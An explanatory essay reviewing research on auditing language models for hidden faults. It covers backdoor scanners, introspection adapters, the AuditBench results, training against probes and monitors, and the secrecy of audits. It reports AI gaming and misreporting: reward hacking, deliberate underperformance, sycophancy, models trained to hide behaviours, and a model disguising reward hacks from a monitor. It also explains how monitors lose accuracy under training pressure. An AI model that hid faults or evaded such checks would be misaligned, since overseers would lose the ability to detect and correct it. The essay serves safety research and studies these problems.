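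Microsoft has built a scanner that tries to recover memorized examples of the data used to plant a backdoor. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner detected 36 of 41 models whose backdoors always produce the same output, with no false alarms on 13 clean models. With so few clean models, that result is still compatible with a false positive rate as high as 20%. The scanner may also miss triggers that depend on context.

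That is a serious limitation for auditors who worry about deception, because a model that lies whenever lying would help it has no trigger phrase for them to find.

Trigger searches have also found faults that nobody planted. A model that has mostly seen cows on grass may learn to treat grass as a sign of a cow, and TrojAI detectors sometimes flagged clean models because of shortcuts like this. Ordinary training can therefore produce faults that resemble backdoors. But the detectors could find these faults, so this isn't evidence that training favors faults they can't find.

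### Comparing a model before and after training

If the auditor has an earlier version of the model, they can subtract its weights from the current ones. This removes most of what the model already knew and leaves much less to search. The auditor can analyze the difference directly or compare the two models' activations on the same text. *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* (Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026) describes one tool for this comparison, the crosscoder, which learns a shared set of features for both models and shows which features training has added or altered.

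A crosscoder shows where a model changed, but the auditor still has to work out what the change means. An introspection adapter is meant to make the model explain it. Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, made hundreds of copies of one model, each with a different known behavior. They then trained a single adapter, a small set of extra weights, that made each copy describe its own behavior when asked. An auditor can attach this adapter to a new model derived from the same original.

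The adapter sometimes works on behaviors very unlike those it was trained on. Britain's AI Security Institute had built two models that deliberately underperform, and ten detection methods had failed to identify them reliably. With the adapter, these models described some kind of deliberate underperformance in 33% of their answers, compared with 15.8% for similar models that don't underperform. The difference is useful evidence, but the false positive rate is too high for an auditor to rely on one answer.

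Comparing a model with an earlier version can also miss behaviors that the earlier version already had. Shenoy and colleagues tested this with two behaviors. The model described the behavior correctly in 22% to 26% of answers when they added it after training the adapter, but in only 8% to 10% when it was already in the original model. This matters for selection because a fault that gets past one audit may become part of the version that the next audit uses for comparison. An auditor can reduce this risk by also comparing the new model with much older versions.

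### Feature dictionaries

A feature dictionary translates a model's activations into something closer to concepts. Researchers usually build one with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to reconstruct the activations from a few features in a long list. They work out what each feature means by looking at the text that activates it. An auditor can then run the model on prompts and check whether any suspicious features activate.

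*LLM Forensics* (2026) examined models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters that switched from English to French or German after a fixed trigger. Some features separated prompts with the trigger from other prompts almost perfectly. But the features that detected the trigger didn't necessarily control the switch, so a feature that matches a fault may not explain how the fault works. The researchers also knew the triggers and could include them in their prompts, which an auditor usually can't do.

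### How well do these tools work in a full audit?

The benchmark *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, February 2026) compared many auditing tools on the same models. The researchers gave each copy of Llama 3.3 70B one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattering users, favoring Russia's interests in policy discussions, or faking solutions to impossible programming problems.

They implanted each behavior in two ways, by training the model on either documents that described the behavior or conversations that demonstrated it. They then trained the models not to admit to the behavior. The milder version of this training used example answers that didn't reveal the behavior, and the stronger version also penalized confessions. The 14 behaviors, two implanting methods and two levels of training against disclosure gave 56 models.

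An AI agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and ended each investigation with ten guesses. An investigation succeeded if any of its guesses described the hidden behavior.

| What the agent had besides ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| A second AI model that wrote many texts for the audited model to continue | 58.0% |
| A second AI model that set up conversations in which the audited model wrote the user's messages | 53.2% |
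| A second AI model that wrote many questions and the openings of the answers | 51.6% |
| Summaries of automated behavioral audits | 30.9% |
| A tool that pushed the model's activations toward honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools didn't look inside the model. Five others, including a feature dictionary and the honesty tool in the last row, read or altered its activations. Their average effect depended on how the researchers had trained the model.

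| How the behavior was implanted | Training against disclosure | Average effect of the five internal tools on success |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Milder | Up 6.7 percentage points |
| Conversations | Milder | Less than 1 point either way |
| Documents | Stronger | Down 3.5 points |
| Conversations | Stronger | Down 3.8 points |

Models that learned from conversations and received the stronger training were the hardest to audit. The average success rate across all tools was 22.2% for these models, compared with 51.3% for models that learned from documents and received the milder training.

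Some of the failures came from how the agent used its tools. For the model that faked programming solutions, the feature dictionary pointed to programming problems with specified inputs and outputs, but the agent kept asking generic questions about puzzles and code. For a model with a hidden bias against AI regulation, the dictionary raised the number of successful investigations from 1 in 16 to 8 in 16. A more capable agent might get more out of the same tools.

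None of these tools analyzes the weights alone, so AuditBench provides little evidence about methods that never run the model. It also can't measure how often the agent would report a hidden behavior in a model that has none, because all 56 models have one.

The introspection adapter scored 59% on AuditBench, ahead of every other tool in that comparison. But Sheshadri and colleagues later fixed an error in their training data and retrained the affected models, so the 59% isn't directly comparable with the 58% in the table.

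*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) reports that another audit method, based on retraining a limited number of parameters, worked on all seven AuditBench models tested. The researchers had screened 13 models and kept only those that showed their behavior in more than half of the relevant tests and clearly more often than an ordinary model did. This made the experiment cleaner but excluded faint behaviors, which a real audit would probably be most likely to miss.

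### Finding a hidden objective

AuditBench gives each model one behavior, but a real model might have many faults with a common cause. Sheshadri and colleagues report that three of the four teams in Anthropic's 2025 auditing game found the hidden objective, a form of reward hacking.

Shenoy and colleagues tried their adapter on an open copy of that model, which other researchers had trained to exploit the biases of reward models in dozens of ways. The copy's answers disclosed 2 of 52 such behaviors without the adapter and 16 with it, but never mentioned the objective of earning high scores from reward models. A developer who trained away only those 16 behaviors would leave the other 36 in place, and possibly the objective that produced them.

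### Is there evidence of selection?

There is good evidence that weight audits miss some faults, but almost none that selection favors the faults they miss. In TrojAI and AuditBench, researchers implanted faults and then tested the detectors. They didn't build new models from the ones that passed, so the audits couldn't affect which faults later models had.

AuditBench comes closest to answering this question. Its stronger training penalized models for confessing in conversation, and tools that read activations then stopped helping the auditing agent, even though nobody had trained the models against those tools. Pressure from one kind of audit may therefore make other kinds less useful. But the researchers set out to make the behaviors hard to find, and the result may reflect the agent's limitations as much as the models' internals.

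Implanted faults may also differ from those that ordinary training produces. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that the narrow training used to implant faults changes a small part of the model, which may make their models easier to audit than models whose faults developed more gradually.

Yoshida and colleagues studied more realistic faults, using 213 public models that other people had trained for various purposes. They used 1,523 prompts to measure whether each model had become more or less willing to comply with harmful requests, then trained adapters to describe these changes. The adapters also worked to some extent on models and types of harm they had not been trained on. This is a better test of whether auditors can find the side effects of ordinary training. But the adapters were trained on the results of behavioral tests, so they may learn to overlook the faults those tests miss.

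To test for selection, researchers could start with a fault that arises in ordinary training, such as cheating on programming tasks, and keep an independent record of which models have it. In one set of runs, they would audit the weights of many models and build the next round only from those that passed. In a second set, they would choose the same number of models at random. If selection favors hidden faults, the audit should miss a growing share of faulty models in the first set but not in the second. If the audit got worse in both, the cause would probably be some other change in the models, as may have happened with Android malware.

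Such an experiment would be practical with small models. Researchers could also repeat it using the weight detector's score during training, which should make selection much stronger.

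## Is it safer to discard a model that fails than to retrain it?

A developer whose model fails an audit can keep training it until it passes, or discard it and train another. Discarding is usually safer because much less information about the audit reaches the next model. But it works only if some of the developer's training methods produce sound models, and it works less well as the developer learns which methods lead to a pass.

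### How a verdict gets back into development

The table lists seven routes, roughly in order of how much information they carry. A checkpoint is a version of a model saved during training.

| Route | What the developer does | What gets back into development |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Adds a detector's score to the loss | For every weight, which direction would lower the score |
| Reward | Raises or lowers the reward for each answer | A number for each answer |
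| Filtered data | Removes flagged examples before training | Which examples remain |
| Choice among checkpoints | Keeps the version that did best in the audit | One choice among the saved versions |
| Fixing flagged bugs | Repairs the training tasks on which a monitor caught cheating | Which tasks change |
| Turning incidents into tests | Adds misbehavior caught in real use to later audits | What future models have to pass |
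| Memory | Reuses methods that passed before | A general sense of what works |

In the programming experiments by Wong and colleagues, the model wrote 256 answers per update for 400 updates, so a monitor could give about 102,000 verdicts in one run. A gradient carries even more information, because it gives a direction for each of the model's roughly 4 billion weights at every update. Picking the best of 32 checkpoints gives only as much information as five yes-or-no answers.

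A weak route can still matter if developers use it for years. It can also become a strong one, as happened when Anthropic generated training dilemmas modeled on its honeypot tests.

### An example in which discarding works

*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* (2026) summarizes an example that Matt MacDermott published in March 2025. A developer has a list of ideas for training a model, 10% of which produce a sound model. The developer also has a test that 90% of sound models pass and 90% of unsound models fail. But a small change to the weights of an unsound model that fails the test would make it pass without making it sound.

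Out of 1,000 ideas, 100 would produce sound models, of which 90 would pass. The other 900 would produce unsound models, of which 90 would also pass. A developer who tries ideas at random and discards every failure therefore ends up with a sound model 50% of the time. Only 18% of the models pass, so it takes about six attempts on average to get a passing model.

If the developer instead penalizes failure during training, training can make the small change that turns a fail into a pass. Nearly every model then passes, but only 10% of them are sound, the same share as if there had been no test.

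The same result follows from a general formula:

odds of soundness after a pass = odds before the test × (share of sound models that pass / share of unsound models that pass)

Discarding models that fail raises the odds that a passing model is sound from 1:9 to 1:1, because sound models pass nine times as often as unsound ones. If failing models are instead retrained with a penalty, both kinds nearly always pass, so the odds stay at about 1:9.

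The 10% figure assumes that the penalty makes no model sound, which is too pessimistic for some real cases. For example, Fel and colleagues' model nearly stopped cheating when they trained it with a probe's score. If a penalty raised the share of sound models above 50%, retraining would be safer than discarding in the numerical example, even though the test would no longer reveal anything.

### What if developers learn what passes?

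MacDermott's calculation assumes that the developer picks each idea without regard to earlier results. Real developers remember what passed and try something similar next time.

Suppose they learn enough that half of unsound models pass. Out of 1,000 models, 90 sound ones and 450 unsound ones now pass, so only 17% of the models that pass are sound. The overall pass rate has tripled from 18% to 54%, and the developer needs about two attempts instead of six, which would look like progress to anyone who tracked only the pass rate.

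Developers may also get better at making sound models. To bring the figure back to 50% with the weakened test, they would have to raise the share of ideas that work from 10% to about 36%.

A fixed test is especially vulnerable to this kind of learning. In October 2026, Anthropic reported that repeated attempts eventually got harmful training data past a fixed screen.

In *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence*, Eicher (2026) simulated a population of models in which those with better alignment scores were copied more often. Each model held a set of "beliefs", each with a test score and a true value. A belief counted as deceptive if it scored well but did harm.

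When test scores were unrelated to true value, the share of deceptive beliefs rose from an expected 25% at the start to about 35% at the end. In another version, 10% of beliefs came from a deceptive group, and 32% of the final beliefs were deceptive. Comparing those two figures exaggerates the increase, because the final one can also include harmful beliefs from a neutral group. Stricter selection mostly made the population settle sooner and had little effect on its final state.

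In simulations, Eicher found significantly less deception only when the evaluators improved and the tests changed over time. The simulated beliefs are just pairs of numbers, so the results show how selection could work but not how strong it is among real models.

### Shared failures, rare successes and limited budgets

A developer's training ideas are unlikely to succeed or fail independently. They tend to use similar data and methods, and often come from the same people. If one idea fails for a reason that applies to all of them, trying another won't help.

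In the extreme case, there is a 10% chance that all of the developer's ideas work and a 90% chance that none of them do. The chance that a model is sound then depends on how many failed before it:

| Failures before the first pass | Ideas succeed or fail independently | Ideas all succeed or all fail |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% |
| One | 50% | 10% |
| Two | 50% | About 1% |

In the extreme case, a developer who keeps trying models until one passes ends up with a sound model only 10% of the time, so the test has achieved nothing. Real cases probably fall somewhere in between. Anyone judging a model that passed needs to know how many similar models failed first.

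Sound models may also be much rarer than one in ten. If only 1% of ideas work, passing MacDermott's test raises the chance that a model is sound to about 8%, and it takes about nine attempts to get a pass. If sound models are only twice as likely to pass as unsound ones, a pass raises the chance from 1% to 2%.

Training a large model is expensive, so the developer may run out of money before a model passes. With a pass rate of 18%, there is a 55% chance that three models in a row will fail. If the developer then releases the third one anyway, that model has only about a 1% chance of being sound. A developer in this position would also be tempted to train the last model until it passed.

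Going back to an earlier checkpoint costs less than retraining from scratch. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* points out that the chance of success on the next try depends on how far back the developer goes and how much the audit revealed about what went wrong. Going back only a short way saves money, but that checkpoint may already contain the cause of the fault.

*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* also quotes the researcher Beren Millidge, who suggests that models adjusted more times should face proportionally greater scrutiny. If six unsound models each have a 10% chance of passing a test, there is a 47% chance that at least one will pass. To keep that chance at 10%, the test would have to pass fewer than 2% of unsound models. The developer therefore needs a better test with each attempt, but even a hidden test becomes less reliable with reuse.

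### Discarding answers and data

There is little direct evidence about discarding whole models, but researchers have tested what happens when developers discard individual answers or training examples.

Wong and colleagues compared three ways of using a monitor during training. The first made the penalty proportional to the monitor's score, the second applied a fixed penalty to every flagged answer, and the third dropped flagged answers from training.

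The model wrote 16 answers to each problem. If six of them involve cheating and the monitor flags four, penalizing those four makes them less likely and favors the two the monitor missed. Dropping the four instead keeps information about what the monitor caught out of training. But the two missed answers still receive full reward, which can still make undetected cheating more common.

The results fit this account. When a probe was the monitor, penalties had shifted the model's activations in a way that lowered the probe's scores. Dropping flagged answers completely prevented this shift, but models still learned to cheat in ways the probe had missed from the start. When a language model was the monitor, dropping answers had no benefit.

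Wong and colleagues recommend dropping flagged answers when the monitor is a probe. But in their own test on short biographies, an improved setup that included dropping answers reduced invented details by only about 9 percentage points, and it would have done slightly better with penalties instead. The probe detected only about 30% of the bad answers that emerged in training, and dropping flagged answers can't remove the ones the probe misses.

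Filtering also fails when the fault isn't visible in the examples. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) describes an experiment in which student models wrote answers and learned from a misaligned teacher's guidance. Before each update, a judge removed answers that looked misaligned, which left 80% to 85% of them. This made almost no difference to how often the trained students gave misaligned answers:

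| Student model | With filtering | Without filtering |
|---|---|---|
| Llama | 39.6% | 39.3% |
| Qwen | 37.6% | 36.8% |
| OLMo | 33.8% | 34.4% |

The fault apparently came from the teacher's influence on all the answers, including those that looked fine. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* cites a similar result by MacDiarmid and colleagues, who found that a model trained on another model's transcripts still learned to reward hack, even though they had first removed the transcripts that involved reward hacking.

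Filtering can also reduce one fault while increasing another. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026), a model wrote several answers to each question, a reward model picked the best one, and the first model then trained on it. This reduced broad misalignment in 15 of 20 runs but increased sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, in 18 of 20. The average changes were small: misalignment fell by 0.5 percentage points and sycophancy rose by 1.5. A developer who measured only misalignment would have thought the filter was working.

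Better filters may help a little. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) tested filtering out training examples that were predicted to cause misalignment. On an automated audit of GPT-4.1, ordinary training raised the misalignment score by 0.13, and training on the filtered data raised it by 0.09. Training on a random half of the data raised it by 0.21, which is hard to explain and suggests that differences of a few hundredths may not mean much.

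In Baker and colleagues' experiment, a filter chose among finished answers without changing the model. The experiment avoided these problems because nothing learned from the answers the filter chose.

### Selection through developers' choices

A developer who never trains on a monitor's verdicts may still use them to decide what to fix. For example, 100 training tasks might have flaws that let a model cheat, and the monitor might detect the cheating on 80 of them. If the developer repairs those 80, the model has far fewer ways to cheat, but the only cheating that training still rewards is the kind the monitor misses.

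Schulz (2025) argues in *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* that repairs like these favor misbehavior that evades the monitor, and that using the monitor's findings to choose training methods does too. Baker and colleagues' lack of evidence for such an effect is only mildly reassuring, because a monitor can't measure the cheating it misses.

The developer can reduce this bias by also looking for flaws without the monitor, for instance by having people examine a random sample of tasks. Some of the repairs would then remove flaws that the monitor misses.

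Selection can also operate across the industry. Ferrara notes that models with high scores on well-known benchmarks get more attention, and that developers adjust their next models to score well on the same tests. Ferrara calls this functionally identical to training on human ratings, which seems too strong because a benchmark score carries far less information than thousands of ratings of individual answers. But benchmark scores influence many developers at once, including those who never see each other's failed models.

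Turning incidents into tests has a similar effect if developers learn about incidents mostly through their monitors. The tests then get better at covering visible misbehavior but not hidden misbehavior. New tests are still worth having, especially if developers use them only to decide whether to release a model.

### Should developers train on detectors at all?

In *AGI Ruin*, Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, argues that training against a detector of bad thoughts partly favors better thoughts and partly favors bad thoughts that are harder to detect. He writes that "optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability."

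In *The Most Forbidden Technique*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz argues that developers may train on a model's final output but should never train on how the model produced it, or on the tools that reveal how. Developers need those tools to detect misbehavior, and training on them could make them unreliable.

Mowshowitz also argues that any use of a monitor's findings that affects a model puts some pressure on what the monitor reads. Taken literally, this includes discarding a model that fails. But a monitor is useless to a developer who never acts on its findings, so it is more useful to compare how much pressure each use creates. Six pass-or-fail verdicts create far less pressure than 100,000 rewards.

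Neel Nanda, one of Wong's co-authors, defends research on the technique in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* (2026). He argues that all training rewards some imperfect stand-in for good behavior, and he sees no fundamental reason why developers may use a model's output as the stand-in but not its activations. Activations might also help developers reward things they can't easily judge from the output, such as whether the model acted for the right reason.

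Nanda supports the technique conditionally. He finds it more promising when the model has an easy way to behave well, because training usually takes the easiest path. If the model can do well on a task only by defeating the detector, the detector has to be very robust. He also worries more about regularly refitting a probe during training than about leaving it unchanged. Refitting probably works better in the short run, but he expects it to produce models that no probe can read.

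Steven Byrnes takes a position between these two. He shares Yudkowsky and Mowshowitz's view of today's language models, but his essay *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* defends a different design, based on the human brain. He argues that the brain stores beliefs and desires separately, and that beliefs change when predictions turn out wrong, while desires change in response to reward. In an AI system built this way, a detector could read the system's beliefs and use them to set the reward. The reward would change only the system's desires, so training would have no direct way to alter the beliefs that the detector reads.

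Byrnes later added that the design could still select for evasion. If the system happened on a deceptive plan that the detector missed, the reward would make it repeat that plan. The design could therefore spread such plans without creating them, much as malaria testing spread parasites that already lacked HRP2. Language models have no known division between beliefs and desires, so developers can't simply apply this idea to them.

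*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* proposes using some of the available detectors for training and the rest for evaluation. If the evaluation detectors catch most of what the training detectors miss, the developer has a good chance of noticing a hidden fault before release and trying again.

It also recommends more targeted responses than a penalty. For example, a language model could describe a detected fault in general terms, and the developer could turn that description into a principle to train on. Kutasov and colleagues' results give this some support, since training on ethical advice improved behavior more broadly than training on dilemmas like those in the test. However, the essay's author thinks the developer should probably just not deploy a model caught scheming.

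### Which disagreements can experiments settle?

Many of the disagreements are factual, and researchers have begun to test them. In February 2026, Nanda listed several open questions, including whether a new probe would still work on a model trained against an old one. A new probe did still work in Fel and colleagues' experiments.

He also asked how much harder a probe is to break when its score affects only the reward and training can't adjust the activations directly. Fel and colleagues found that the original probe remained fairly accurate in that case. Wong and colleagues found that a reward penalty alone shifted the model's activations and lowered the probe's scores, but only after cheating had become common. Using a probe's score only in the reward therefore seems to help without making the probe safe to train on.

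So far, the evidence on refitting probes goes against Nanda's guess. In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, new probes still worked well after training with constant refitting. But the test was small, and his guess could still hold for longer training or a larger model.

Splitting detectors between training and evaluation works only if they have different blind spots. In three of Wong and colleagues' runs, the accuracy of the judge used in training fell by 43%, and that of three judges not used in training fell by 30% to 34%. Wong and colleagues suggest that stronger or better-instructed judges might have lost less accuracy. But these results show that keeping a detector out of training doesn't guarantee that it will keep working.

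The two sides also disagree about who bears the burden of proof. Bronson Schoen, one of the researchers who studied o3's reasoning about its graders, replied to Nanda that developers tend to assume a technique is harmless until someone shows otherwise. He wants them to keep a detector they have good reason to trust and never train on it. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, agrees and thinks the chain of thought is the best candidate for that detector. Nanda answered that untested assumptions are a poor reason to rule out promising research. Experiments can inform this argument, but they can't determine how much evidence a developer should need before using a technique on its most capable models.

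A complete ban would be easier to follow than conditions about frozen probes and separate detectors. But Anthropic and OpenAI both accidentally graded some of their models' reasoning, so developers would need automatic checks under either policy.

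## Can auditors keep their methods secret?

Auditors can hide their test questions for a limited number of verdicts and the date of an inspection for as long as they like. The method is harder to hide because developers see the results, often have to help the auditor, and in many cases run the audit themselves.

Secrecy also offers limited protection, because a developer who doesn't know how an audit works can still select for the faults it misses by building on the models that pass. Spammers had to work out what a filter was looking for, but the Swedish chlamydia variant spread because common tests happened to miss it.

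### Method, questions and timing

An auditor can hide the method, the test items, or the time or target of the inspection. The method is what the auditor measures and how, such as a probe at a particular layer or a comparison with an earlier model's weights. The test items are the particular questions, prompts or staged situations. Hiding the time or target could mean not revealing which week the inspection will happen or which of a million conversations it will cover.

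Changing the date of an audit takes almost no effort and writing new questions takes some, but developing a new method may take years of research. Countries that needed to replace their HRP2 malaria tests, for example, had few good alternatives until 2026. An auditor therefore loses the most if the method stops working.

It also matters who doesn't know about a method. The developer's engineers may use a method every day that the public knows nothing about. A model may have learned about a test from its training text even if the engineers have never read about it.

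### What a verdict gives away

Suppose 1,000 models guess at random on a secret test of 100 yes-or-no questions. Each should get about 50 right, with a standard deviation of 5, but the best will get about 66. A developer who picked that model would be selecting for luck, even though the questions stayed secret. The model would probably get about 50 right on 100 new questions.

The table shows the best score to expect from models that only guess.

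| Models tried | 100 questions | 1,000 questions | 10,000 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 58% | 52% | 51% |
| 100 | 62% | 54% | 51% |
| 1,000 | 66% | 55% | 52% |

If the pass mark on the 100-question test were 60, about 28 of the 1,000 guessers would pass. Only about one of them would also pass a second secret test with new questions, so an auditor with enough questions can easily screen out lucky guessers.

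Scores reveal more when people use them to decide what to build next. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, simulated an analyst who uses scores this way. They generated 10,000 random measurements for each of 20,000 cases and gave every case a random label, so nothing could predict the labels better than chance. The analyst trained on half the cases and held out the other half for testing.

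The analyst kept only measurements that seemed related to the labels in both halves of the data, then combined the 500 strongest into one classifier. It scored over 63% on the held-out half, though its true accuracy was 50%. The best of 10,000 random guessers would have scored about 52% on a test of that length. Most of the false improvement therefore came from combining many small pieces of information that the analyst had learned from the test.

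The analyst in this simulation wasn't trying to cheat. Choosing variables this way is common, and so is adjusting a model's training until its test score improves.

### How long does a hidden test last?

Dwork and colleagues designed a method called Thresholdout that lets people reuse a hidden test. When an analyst asks how well a pattern found in the training data holds up, Thresholdout compares the results on the training data and the hidden data. If they are close, it only confirms the training result. If they are far apart, the analyst has overfitted, meaning that the pattern is largely a coincidence in the training data. Thresholdout then gives the hidden result with random noise added. After doing this a fixed number of times, it stops answering.

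A confirmation reveals very little about the hidden data, so the analyst can ask for a great many. Dwork and colleagues prove that the number of questions can grow exponentially with the size of the hidden test, provided the number of overfitted results grows more slowly than the square of that size. These are rates of growth, so they don't guarantee that a test with 100 items will stay reliable after 10,000 overfitted results. In the simulation, Thresholdout prevented the false improvement, although the researchers used looser settings than their proof requires.

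*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) proposes a scoring method for machine-learning competitions in which teams repeatedly submit predictions and see their scores on a public leaderboard. The method shows a new score only if it beats the team's previous best by some margin, and otherwise repeats the old score. With a margin of 2 percentage points, a team can see at most about 50 improvements, no matter how many times it submits.

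In the table below, *k* is the number of models submitted and *n* is the number of hidden test items. The formulas leave out constants, so they show how the error grows but not its exact size.

| How people use the test | What they see | How large the error can get |
|---|---|---|
| They choose all the models in advance | Every score | Grows like √(log *k* / *n*) |
| They use earlier scores to design later models | Every score | Can grow like √(*k* / *n*) |
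| They use earlier scores, with the Ladder | Only clear improvements | Grows no faster than (log *k* / *n*)^(1/3) |

If the number of submissions rises from 100 to 10,000, the error in the second row can grow tenfold, while the Ladder's limit rises by only about 26%. Blum and Hardt also prove that no leaderboard can do better than the first row in the worst case.

However, the guarantee is weak for tests of a practical size. With 1,000 submissions and 4,000 hidden items, Blum and Hardt's formula guarantees leaderboard accuracy only to within a little over 20 percentage points. Guaranteeing accuracy to within 5 points would take several hundred thousand items, and some tests of AI honesty use only 100 prompts.

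The Ladder did much better than this in practice. Blum and Hardt simulated a participant who tried to inflate a score on 4,000 hidden items as much as possible. The ordinary leaderboard quickly became inaccurate, while the Ladder's error stayed within what chance alone would produce. They also reran a real competition from the website Kaggle, with 1,785 submissions from 200 teams. The Ladder's ranking was almost the same as Kaggle's, because the teams had done little overfitting.

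Blum and Hardt suggest that if people use a hidden test only to check whether their latest model is clearly better than their previous best, they are in effect following the Ladder's rule without knowing it. Reusing a test is therefore not always as harmful as it is in the worst case.

An auditor can go further and report only a pass or a fail. After four failures, a developer knows only that those four models failed on the hidden situations, so it could have chosen the fifth model in advance. The first row of the table therefore applies until a model passes. With 1,000 hidden situations, one model's measured rate of misconduct will be within 4.3 percentage points of its true rate with 95% confidence. If 20 models are tried in this way, all 20 measured rates will be within 5.8 points of the true rates with the same confidence.

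This assumes that the developer learns nothing else about the items. Developers who share results, or one who enters models under several names, can learn more from the same test. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the amount of test data the Ladder needs grows roughly in proportion to the number of accounts a participant controls. Halving the permitted error takes about eight times as much data.

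*The Generic Holdout* (2018) recommends that researchers develop their ideas on one set of data and use a protected set only to confirm the results before publication. A similar split would suit audits. A developer could use one test during development and leave a hidden one to an auditor who decides whether to release the system.

These methods ensure that a score on the hidden items is close to the score on other items of the same kind, but they don't remove the blind spot. If all the hidden situations involve office work, the Ladder can keep the score accurate for office work, but a model that deceives only patients will still pass, no matter how many secret questions the auditor has.

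A hidden test also can't last long as a training reward, because a single training run can use about 100,000 of its verdicts. The kind of feedback may matter too. In Anthropic's stress test, Claude Mythos Preview disguised reward hacks successfully only when it had many tries and could see the monitor's comments, though the experiment doesn't show how much each condition helped.

### Air pollution on days without monitoring

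*Unwatched Pollution* (Zou 2021) shows what can happen when the method is sound but everyone knows the schedule. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) uses monitoring stations to check whether counties meet national limits on fine particles in the air. To save money, it lets many stations measure only once every six days, and it publishes each year's dates in advance.

To measure pollution on the other five days, Zou used data from a satellite that passed over each area at about 10:30 every morning. From 2001 to 2013, the air around these stations contained 1.6% less particle pollution on monitored days than on unmonitored ones, a gap about as large as the difference between weekdays and weekends. There was no such gap around stations that measured every day, and the gap disappeared when a station closed.

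The gap was much larger than average, at over 7%, when a county's recent pollution had come close to the legal limit, and almost zero when the same county's air had recently been good. Local governments seem to have played a part. Across 346 cities and metropolitan areas, Zou found that public warnings asking people to pollute less were 10% more likely on days when the monitors were running.

The evidence that the schedule caused the gap is strong, because little else changes every six days. But 1.6% is a small effect, and most counties probably did nothing to exploit the schedule. Similarly, developers may have little reason to prepare for an audit they expect to pass easily.

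The EPA could have chosen the dates at random, but it wanted to avoid the administrative cost. Monitoring every day would have removed the problem. According to the agency's 1993 figures, running a station daily cost about $41,000 a year, roughly twice the $21,000 it cost to run one every sixth day.

### When is it better to announce the test?

Surprise inspections aren't always best. In *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test*, Lazear (2006) compares school exams with police enforcement of speed limits.

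Suppose a driver gains $20 worth of time by speeding on a road, and the police can watch 10% of roads. If the fine is $100 and nobody knows where the police are, speeding costs an average of $10, so everyone speeds everywhere. Announcing the locations would work better, because drivers would slow down on those roads. If the fine is $300, speeding costs an average of $30 when the locations are secret. Secrecy then works better than an announcement, because nobody speeds anywhere.

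An earlier version, *Speeding, Tax Fraud, and Teaching to the Test* (Lazear, 2004), applies this to students. Telling students what will be on the exam increases learning among those who find it difficult and reduces it among those who find it easy. By this reasoning, an auditor with few tests and little power to punish may do better to announce a short list of requirements.

The comparison fits developers better than models. A developer who fears an inspection may prepare for everything it might cover. Training changes a model only in response to penalties the model receives, so a secret test that rarely runs has little direct effect on its behavior. Announced tests can also teach a model too narrow a lesson, as Claude Sonnet 4.5's training on test-like dilemmas apparently did.

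### The Federal Reserve reveals its models

Each year, the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, estimates how much large banks would lose in a hypothetical recession. It uses the results to decide how much capital the banks must hold to absorb losses. The scenario is the test item, and the models used to estimate losses from it are the method.

The Fed used to keep most of its stress test method secret. According to Duke University's *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests* (2020), the Fed gave only a broad description of its models until 2018. From 2019, it released more about certain equations and showed how the models would treat imaginary portfolios of loans, but it still didn't fully reveal the models.

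*Model Secrecy and Stress Tests* (Leitner and Williams, 2023) analyzes mathematically whether a regulator should reveal the models it uses to test banks. If the regulator reveals them, banks can game them. If it keeps them secret, banks may avoid socially beneficial investments for fear of failing the test. The regulator can solve the second problem by making the test easier, but revealing something about the models may still be better, for example if a shortage of capital would do little damage.

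Banks wanted more disclosure and sued in December 2024. According to Hintze (2026), they complained that opaque models produced volatile and sometimes unjust results. In November 2025, the Federal Reserve (2025) invited public comment on its models and proposed a permanent process for disclosing them. GRIP's *Fed votes to publish supervisory stress test models* notes that critics feared disclosure would invite gaming.

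The Federal Reserve (2026) finalized the changes to its stress tests on September 30. The board voted 6 to 1 to seek comments on its models and scenarios every year and to average each bank's results over two years (Campbell, 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*). The averaging will begin in 2028, so that it covers only models the public has had a chance to comment on (鲍 [Bao], *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革*). The Fed expects the changes to make capital requirements about half as volatile without materially changing their overall level.

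Banking groups argue that outside comments make the test more accurate and help banks plan. Michael Barr, the governor who voted against the changes, warned that they would significantly weaken the test and make banks less resilient. Christopher Appel, a former Fed official now at the advocacy group Better Markets, objects to using the test to set capital requirements at all, according to Bao. He considers it increasingly hollow and thinks the Fed should instead use stress tests flexibly to look for weaknesses.

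It is too early to know who is right about gaming. All the large banks passed the 2026 test, but they took it before the Fed finalized the new rules. A high pass rate in later years won't settle the question either, since banks could pass because they are safer or because they have learned which risks the models miss. To tell the difference, researchers would need an independent measure of risk, as Zou had for pollution.

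Kupiec, in *A regulatory stress test to-do list*, instead criticizes the old system because regulators kept the details of their models confidential, so nobody outside could verify how accurate the models were. Using data from the 2008 financial crisis, Kupiec argues that secrecy and inaccurate models could together lead banks to put their resources in the wrong places.

### Who must not know about an AI audit?

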